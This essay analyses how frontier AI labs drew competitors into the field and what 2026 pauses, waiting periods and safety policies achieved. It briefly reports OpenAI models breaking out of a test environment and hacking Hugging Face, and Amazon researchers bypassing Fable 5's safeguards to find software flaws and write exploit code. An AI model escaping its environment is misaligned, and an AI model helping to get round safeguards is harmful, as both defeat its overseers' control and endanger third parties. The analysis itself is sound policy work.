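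Much of this would have happened without any safety-motivated lab. Google published the transformer, released the language model BERT in 2018, and followed GPT-3 within a year with a much larger model, Switch-C. Falling costs also meant that somebody was bound to find out what large models could do. Chips had been getting cheaper for decades, and if the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.6 million in three years.

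The falling cost isn't fully independent evidence, because the labs' own research caused some of the fall. The value of scale also wasn't obvious in advance. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because researchers lacked "key ideas", and that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. If OpenAI's chief scientist thought scale mattered less than ideas, Google's managers could easily have gone on thinking the same for years.

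Estimates of the delay vary widely. Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months. A critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. These could both be right, since the critic imagines a world without OpenAI, not just one without news of GPT-3. Google's hesitation makes a delay of more than a year believable in that world.

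### Methods that anyone could read

Published research helped newcomers get started. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power grow. Competitors could use it to estimate what they would get for their money. Four of the researchers, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

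Some of the most useful published work began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others described how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two results is better. They wanted AI to follow human wishes that are hard to write down. The method later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Christiano has argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. This may be true, but one could use the same argument to defend publishing almost any advance.

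OpenAI shared its research partly to recruit staff. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Competition with Google for researchers encouraged OpenAI to publish work that later competitors could use.

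Liang thought published work had opened the field. He told Yu that big companies and start-ups would both have their own large language models by 2024, because these models all rested on public papers and code. Copying existing work was cheap, he said, while original research cost far more because it took many experiments. A year later he said that technology has no secrets, but that replicating it takes time and money.

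His figures show how much the papers left out. He estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training, and the other to less efficient use of data. A company could enter the field using public papers, but it needed more than those to reach the frontier.

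Safety-motivated labs were also only one source of these methods. Liang's interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama. If OpenAI had published nothing, newcomers would still have had the transformer and a large academic literature, though perhaps not Llama, which Meta built after GPT-3 had shown that the approach worked. Anthropic contributed even less. It said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work that would speed up capabilities.

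### Distillation by Chinese developers

Labs choose what they publish, but a rival can distil a lab's model without permission. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that the technique is "not inherently nefarious". Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and academics distil companies' models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a lab's model in violation of its terms of use.

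The accusations built up during 2026. In February OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling American models, according to Mahmood, who later gave evidence to the same committee. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, gives the most detailed figures. It accuses three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

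| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming and computer use |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |

The White House made a similar accusation in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

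Chinese officials rejected all this. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. In July, Beijing had countered that American companies train their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's reply relies heavily on calling distillation normal, which is not the same as denying that Chinese companies copied American models this way.

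The accusers are competitors or a rival government, so outside evidence is valuable. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. Together with the labs' records, this makes it very likely that distillation is widespread.

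How much distillation helps is much less clear. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on it. But Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, and it makes this claim in response to people who cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

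DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are surprisingly few. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total about one ten-thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could still matter, because good examples of reasoning are far more useful than ordinary text in the last stages of training. Anthropic could also count only exchanges with Claude, and only those it detected.

Distillation would be useful to DeepSeek because good training examples are expensive. Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is a translation of what Liang supposedly told investors in May 2026, including that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality data labelling as its American rivals and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Nobody has confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, DeepSeek was doing a lot of its own labelling,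 which would count against the idea that it relied mainly on answers copied from other models.

The dates don't support distillation as a cause of entry. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the American agencies trace it back to "at least late 2024". By then, DeepSeek had been hiring for two years and had already released V2. Distillation shortens the follower gap for companies already in the field.

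One American lab's withdrawal would do little to stop distillation. The agencies listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, so a Chinese developer that lost access to one could turn to the others. Developers can also switch models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

If Anthropic is right about the importance of distillation, American labs' own products create part of the competition that the labs cite as a reason to keep going. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs use American models as research tools. To the extent that these claims are true, they weaken the case that China would advance just as fast if every American lab stopped.

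### The disagreement over Anthropic

Critics charge that Anthropic's founders drew competitors into frontier AI through what they did at OpenAI, and that the company itself later did the same.

Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have a long lead. He proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently against Amodei's wishes, and the model publicized the benefits of scaling instead of securing the lead he had wanted to use for safety.

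A critic on an AI safety forum concludes that the founders sped up AI while believing they were making it safer, and that nobody else was ready to train on text at that scale. The critic admits that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Altman and Brockman also supported it. If Amodei had refused, OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 anyway, but it might have been smaller or come later.

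This charge is the better supported of the two, but it concerns what the founders did before they started Anthropic. GPT-3 already existed by then, so it should count in judging Amodei's career, but in judging whether the founders were right to start Anthropic in 2021, it should be treated as part of the situation they faced. It is still awkward for them to argue that AI was coming regardless, since they had done more than almost anyone to bring it closer.

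The other charge is that Anthropic's split from OpenAI intensified the race and so brought in xAI and Inflection. One participant argued this in an online debate about Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Another replied that both companies would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out, and the first then retreated to the weaker claim that the two companies might not have raised so much money so quickly.

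Neither explanation fits both companies. Musk launched xAI after ChatGPT, as the reply implies. But Inflection began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason. The reason might have been Anthropic's example as a new company that had raised a lot of money to build large models, or GPT-3, or Suleyman's own years at DeepMind, but no document from the time settles the question.

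Anthropic did little to set off the boom. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, Google, Meta and DeepSeek were already reacting to ChatGPT.

Anthropic may have had a larger effect on the rivals it already had. A participant in the Amazon debate thought that without Anthropic, no other start-up would have come close to OpenAI, and Amazon would have had no comparable company to invest in. Someone replied by asking what would have stopped such a start-up from hiring people away from the top labs. A lack of money probably wouldn't have, but few people knew how to train a frontier model in 2021, so a serious third competitor might have taken a year or two longer to appear.

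### Why rivals stay when the lab leaves

Closing a lab doesn't remove the competitors it drew in. Founding the safer newcomer that attracted two of its three rivals was a mistake, because it raised the risk of catastrophe by 12.9 points. Closing it now would also be a mistake, because all three rivals would remain and the risk would rise by another 4.4 points, from 84.9 to 89.3 per cent.

The rivals now have their own money. Momentum Asia reports that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, with Liang providing 40 per cent. In the unconfirmed transcript, he predicts that only three or four Chinese developers will remain in serious competition. If he is right, the others will leave because they run out of money or customers, and an American lab's closure would only make it easier for them to stay.

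If founders know that people will judge them only by present conditions, they can start a race and then cite it as the reason they must continue. A lab that helped crowd the field should therefore have a stronger duty than a latecomer to support rules that would slow everyone down, even when it has good reasons not to stop alone.

If ChatGPT drew in more money than two years of papers about GPT-3 did, then a lab worried about new competitors in 2026 should think hardest before releasing products that reveal a new way to make money.

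### How well the evidence supports each route

| Route | Rivals it helps to explain | What would probably have happened without it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding in reaction | OpenAI, Anthropic, perhaps xAI | The same researchers at Google, Facebook or OpenAI | Strong |
| Staff leaving | Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, Thinking Machines | Some start-ups by former Google staff | Strong in America, none for DeepSeek |
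| Demonstrations | DeepSeek, and the spending of Google and Meta | Similar investment, probably more than a year later | Strong on timing, weak on whether they would ever have come |
| Published methods | Most language-model developers | Slower entry, using work from Google and universities | Moderate |
| Distillation | None as entrants | Chinese developers further behind | Strong that it happens, weak on how much it matters |

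These routes weaken some labs' founding arguments much more than others'. DeepMind can cite almost none of today's rivals, because nearly all of them came after it, several because of it. OpenAI could fairly cite Google and DeepMind in 2015, but it can't cite Anthropic, and it can cite DeepSeek only as a company that would have arrived later without OpenAI. Anthropic has the best case. OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were all building large language models before it existed, and most of the rest entered because of ChatGPT, not Claude.

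## What happened when a leading lab stopped or slowed in 2026

Anthropic had serious rivals when it was founded, but that doesn't show how fully they could replace it now. Events in 2026 give some evidence. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, and in November the company put off training its next one. OpenAI seems to have slowed too, though few details are public.

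### Almost three weeks without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

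The dispute was partly about whether other models could substitute for Fable 5. The government issued its order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, according to the company. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to prevent the harm that had prompted the order. But Anthropic tested only what the Amazon researchers had tried, and someone else who bypassed the safeguards might be able to do worse.

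The best evidence of where customers went comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), tracked each developer's share of the text that users sent through it. For six of them, this table compares the week of Fable 5's release with the last full week before its return:

| Developer | Share, 9–15 June (%) | Share, 23–29 June (%) | Change (points) |
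|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0 | 6.7 | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3 | 15.1 | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7 | 7.3 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | 20.7 | 17.6 | −3.1 |

The post's daily figures cast doubt on its conclusion that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. Traffic to Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, fell in the three days after Fable 5 disappeared, though two of those days were a weekend. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that many developers would have wanted to try anyway. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the ban, so the ban could at most have affected its release date. The daily figures also imply that Z.ai had 1 or 2 per cent of the traffic in early June, not zero, so its share grew by less than the table suggests.

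Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5 per cent between the week of Fable 5's release and the last week of June, when it was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before the release. Most customers seem to have stayed, presumably by going back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days earlier. Even in July, when Fable 5 was available again, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent of business spending on Anthropic's models, more than any other, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Willison quotes.

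The closest substitute for a lab's newest model may therefore be its previous one. If Anthropic closed, customers would lose both models, so the June figures can't show how many would go to each rival.

OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Its users can change models very easily, so they are probably quicker to leave than a company that has built its work around Claude. OpenAI has less than 5 per cent of the traffic there, so the data would miss most customers who moved to OpenAI's own products. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, but later rebounded.

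There is little sign that rivals changed their releases because Fable 5 was unavailable. OpenAI had the most to gain, but the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Without that request, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 widely while Fable 5 was unavailable. It launched the model in July instead, and by August its annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent in the quarter. By then Fable 5 was back, so the two products were in ordinary competition. On 12 July Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was extending subscribers' access to Fable 5 while OpenAI temporarily loosened its usage limits.

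OpenRouter offered another kind of substitute, called Fusion, which combines several models. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that Fusion outperformed Fable 5. If that holds for ordinary work, customers could get much of what Fable 5 did from models already on the market, though probably not its strongest hacking skills.

The withdrawal can't show how much losing Anthropic would slow AI progress, because the order stopped access to the models, not research. Barring foreign employees from the models may have disrupted some internal work, but Anthropic still released another model, Opus 5, on 24 July. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, and customers had good reason to expect it back.

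### OpenAI's slowdown

In the summer, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The evidence that OpenAI then slowed down is weak. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay wrote that OpenAI had also had to slow by about six weeks in the autumn because of safety problems, but gave no exact dates or source and didn't say whether OpenAI stopped training, research or releases.

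OpenAI's public position hardly suffered. On 18 November its GPT-6.2 Astra was second in Artificial Analysis's ranking. But companies release models months after they start training them, so the effects of an autumn pause might not appear until 2027. Google briefly held first place at the end of October, but this doesn't show that a rival took advantage of the pause, because Google must have begun that model well before the autumn.

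If the commenter is right, OpenAI's slowdown also makes Anthropic's harder to interpret. Both labs would have lost six weeks in the same season, leaving the gap between them about the same, so neither case would show what happens when one lab stops and its closest rival continues.

### Why a six-week delay might cost only three days

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. He says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also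 moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a complete six-week stop would use up half of Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic didn't stop completely, and according to Lifland, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model.

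This estimate mainly assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have. The training run that starts in January should therefore use better methods than a November run would have, which recovers some of the lost time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The estimate implies that the overhang makes up for nearly all of the delay, since two to three days is 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks.

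That recovery seems too complete, and Lifland himself thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Some ideas work only at full scale, so researchers can't learn everything from small experiments that they would from a large run. The estimate also covers only the postponed run, and moving 100 skilled people off capability work could slow Anthropic more than starting the run late, especially if they don't move back in January.

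The true effect could also be zero. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but an honest company could still overestimate how much a delay slowed it down.

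Postponing dangerous AI by two or three days would be a small benefit from a six-week delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to improve security and so prevented somebody from stealing the model, because a thief would get the model's abilities without having to develop them. The estimate doesn't measure the effects of what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

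Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait could have a much larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with its successor later, so the delays add up. Lifland estimated how long such waits would postpone the full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. On 2 December, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

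| Waiting period | Automated AI research | Automated white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the middle columns) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The estimates are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of very wide ranges. He also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If companies could avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update, the delay would be shorter.

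Even the longer wait, 126 days, would gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants the labs to stop altogether and finds 14 days almost laughably short. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, even if all work stopped during each one.

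By comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They work on the same forecasting project, so this is not an independent check either. Still, the pattern makes sense, because postponing one training run barely affects research, a waiting period temporarily denies researchers their newest tool, and a cap on computing power limits the research itself.

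These figures are poor estimates of the delay Anthropic can achieve alone, because Gould and Bostock examine a proposal for AI companies in general, and their delays make most sense if every leading lab waits. If only one lab waits and its rivals keep to their own pace, it can't delay the first superintelligence by more than its lead over the next lab. Suppose a lab is 90 days ahead. If it waits 14 days, it arrives 37 days late but still first, so the first superintelligence comes 37 days later. If it waits 60 days, it would arrive 126 days late, but its rival arrives after 90, so the date moves by only 90 days. A lab that isn't in the lead doesn't change the date by waiting.

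A short wait by a lab with a clear lead may therefore be as effective as the same wait by the whole industry, until the lead runs out. This is a modest argument for the leader, but not for other labs, to act alone.

### What would move if a lab closed

During a pause, a lab's employees keep their jobs, its chips keep running and its customers keep using the models it has already released. If the lab closed, all three would be available to its rivals. A permanent exit could therefore change much more than a pause does, and the effects of a pause may not show whether an exit would speed up or slow down AI progress.

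If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI took over Anthropic's chips in proportion to what they already had, each would have 24 per cent more computing power, based on Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025. They could also hire from its staff, who know how to train some of the best models, and would earn money from many of its former customers.

Suppose again that the leader would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, with its closest rival three months behind. A pause and a closure could then turn out very differently:

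| What the leader does | Rival's pace | Capability arrives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all work for six weeks | Unchanged | Month 25.5 | 1.5 months later |
| Closes | Unchanged | Month 27 | 3 months later |
| Closes | 10% slower | Month 30 | 6 months later |
| Closes | 10% faster | Month 24.5 | About 2 weeks later |
| Closes | 20% faster | Month 22.5 | 6 weeks earlier |

If the leader's staff and chips made the rival more than 12.5 per cent faster, closing the leading lab would make the capability arrive sooner. A speedup that large may be unlikely, because 24 per cent more chips would probably speed up research by less than 24 per cent, and some of Anthropic's staff might leave the industry or refuse to work for its competitors. But a lab can't estimate the effect of closing for good by multiplying the effect of a six-week pause, because its staff and chips could go to rivals if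 it closed.

The rival might instead slow down because it had less to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Neither of Anthropic's interruptions could show much of this effect. During the June interruption, Chinese developers could still learn from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the other, the postponed model didn't exist yet, so nobody had begun to copy it.

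Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks China is less likely to catch up during a slowdown than it seems, because America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a few months' lead in research. The US would keep that advantage during a pause. It would also keep most of it if Anthropic closed and other American companies took over its chips, but the closure would then slow the American frontier less.

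### Rivals' choices take longer to change

Companies plan budgets, hiring and training runs months in advance, so most of what they released in the weeks around an interruption was already under way. A rival that expects a competitor to return in January also has little reason to change its longer-term plans, though it may hurry to take advantage of the competitor's absence.

In Gan's model of an AI race, labs put far less of their computing power into capability research when two compete than when three do. If real labs behaved at all like that, one lab's permanent exit could slow the others, even after they had hired its staff. A six-week delay can't test this prediction because it leaves the number of competitors unchanged.

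Rivals also have to know about a pause before they can respond to it. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November but didn't announce the delay until November 30. Unless other labs heard about it privately, they had no reason to behave differently in its first few weeks, and in early December it was still too soon to tell whether any would follow Anthropic's example.

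## Whether one lab can still change how the others behave

A lab that achieves little by stopping alone might still do good by changing what its rivals do. This can happen in three ways: rivals can copy the lab's practices, legislators can require every developer to do what some already do voluntarily, and rivals can use safety methods the lab has published.

The simplest guess is that a lab's influence is proportional to its share of the field, so one lab among fifteen has a fifth of the influence of one among three. By that measure, Anthropic would have lost most of its influence since 2023, because the number of developers that have trained a very large model has grown from about three to probably fifteen or more. If only the labs near the top matter, it would have lost much less, because there have never been more than a few of them.

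### How imitation is supposed to work

Amodei describes spreading good practice through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls the practice "X" instead of naming one, which makes the story hard to check.

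If he is right, a lab mainly influences the companies that compete with it for staff, however many others there are. OpenAI often loses recruits to Anthropic, but the South Korean search company Naver probably doesn't.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X whether or not it influenced them, so rivals could misjudge how much it matters. He also considers Anthropic's own standard far too low, so getting rivals to copy it would do too little good to make up for a faster race.

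### Safety policies after September 2023

The best-documented case is the frontier safety policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results in February 2026. It had hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, and it says this happened, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

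Governments were pushing in the same direction. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight companies promised on 12 September 2023 to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Such pressure could explain why companies wanted a written safety policy, but not why OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied safeguards to levels of ability. It seems likely that they were partly imitating METR's idea, if not Anthropic's version of it.

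METR had only three policies to compare when it first did so in August 2024, and by December 2025 it counted twelve. The nine later ones have a stronger rival explanation, because most of them look like the result of promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what the summit would have asked for without it. If governments would have requested the same documents anyway, Anthropic may have brought OpenAI's policy forward by about five months and made little difference to the rest. If governments took the format from policies that already existed, Anthropic indirectly influenced all of them. The second seems more likely, though METR would then share the credit.

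### What the later policies left out

The general form of these policies spread further than the parts that would constrain a company. METR found that all twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some kind of accountability. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, which were the core of Anthropic's version, and only seven commit the company to testing for a model's full abilities.

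Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing version of every element would score 54 per cent, so even Anthropic could gain 20 points by copying the others.

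These scores allow a rough test of whether Anthropic influences its closest competitors most. Five of the other companies had also trained a model above the 10^25 threshold by mid-2025. Their average score is 21 per cent, compared with 15 for the remaining six. But OpenAI accounts for much of the difference, and without it the first group's average falls to 18. OpenAI therefore resembles Anthropic strongly, while nearly all the other companies resemble it only weakly.

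Some practices spread little. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while three companies scored 25 per cent and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored lower still, with a median of zero.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and the weights are a matter of judgement. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write the policy that came third. At least one company behaved worse than its documents suggest. xAI published a draft with specific thresholds, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, though it had promised to share such results. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened their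 commitments too, often without a clear justification.

Mistral and the Chinese developers were still missing from METR's list at the end of 2025, and Z.ai's framework came more than two years after Anthropic's first policy.

The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* calls the plan for a race to the top a failure and asks what else could have persuaded other companies to stop racing. The plan did fail by that standard, since no company stopped racing because of a safety policy. It did better at the smaller task of getting companies to say in advance what they would consider dangerous.

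### From company policies to law

A law can bind companies that would never copy a competitor. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company in California can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

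Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies, including its own, "helped to inform" both laws and the European Union's code of practice. This modest claim is probably true, since the laws require much the same documents. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and legislators had other reasons to act. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it.

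Some regulation was therefore likely even without Anthropic. The voluntary policies probably affected its content and made it harder for companies to object. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical.

SB 53 also repeats a weakness of the policies. It requires developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them choose the levels. A new developer in California has to publish a framework, but it may be no better than Cohere's.

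The influence a lab has through a law like SB 53 doesn't shrink as more developers enter the market, because the law applies to each new developer that is large enough. SB 53 would also stay in force if Anthropic closed tomorrow, so it supports the decision to found Anthropic more than the decision to keep it open.

Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and it acknowledges that this hope failed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

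Anthropic says federal action on safety has also been slow because politicians turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cites a RAND report that says security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

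These failures have little to do with the number of rivals. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, would have been just as ambiguous if it had two competitors or twenty.

### Research that rivals can use

The evidence for shared research is weaker. To meet its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make a biological weapon. It began using them in May 2025 and says some other companies have since introduced similar safeguards.

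Other labs might have adopted classifiers even without Anthropic's work. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, already ruled out releasing a model with highly dangerous abilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the risk, and a classifier is an obvious way to do that. Anthropic's work may have saved other labs time, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

Ideas also reach Anthropic from other labs. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes that Amodei, in his November essay, credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer of 2026. If OpenAI developed such a practice first, Anthropic can't count it as part of its own influence, however carefully Anthropic follows it now.

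### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Two months later, OpenAI had evaluators too. The order of events helps distinguish imitation from other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Google DeepMind announces a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations |
| 9 September | Axios reports that OpenAI wants a slower race |
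| 12 September | Altman promises to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has begun to receive access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |

In his reply to Amodei, Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same". He also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Manton Reece quotes the reply in *Pacing the Frontier*, a blog post with the same title as the employees' petition.

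The White House Accord can't have caused that promise, because the accord came 17 days later. By 24 September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) was already discussing how to make such access useful.

The two companies had a common reason to act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, show that OpenAI was worried before Altman answered Amodei. Google DeepMind was also working on outside scrutiny, but in a different form. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, propose cryptographically secure environments to build trust in test results.

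The failures probably explain why OpenAI wanted to do something, but Altman modeled his promise on Anthropic's example. The evidence of imitation is unusually clear because he named the idea he was copying.

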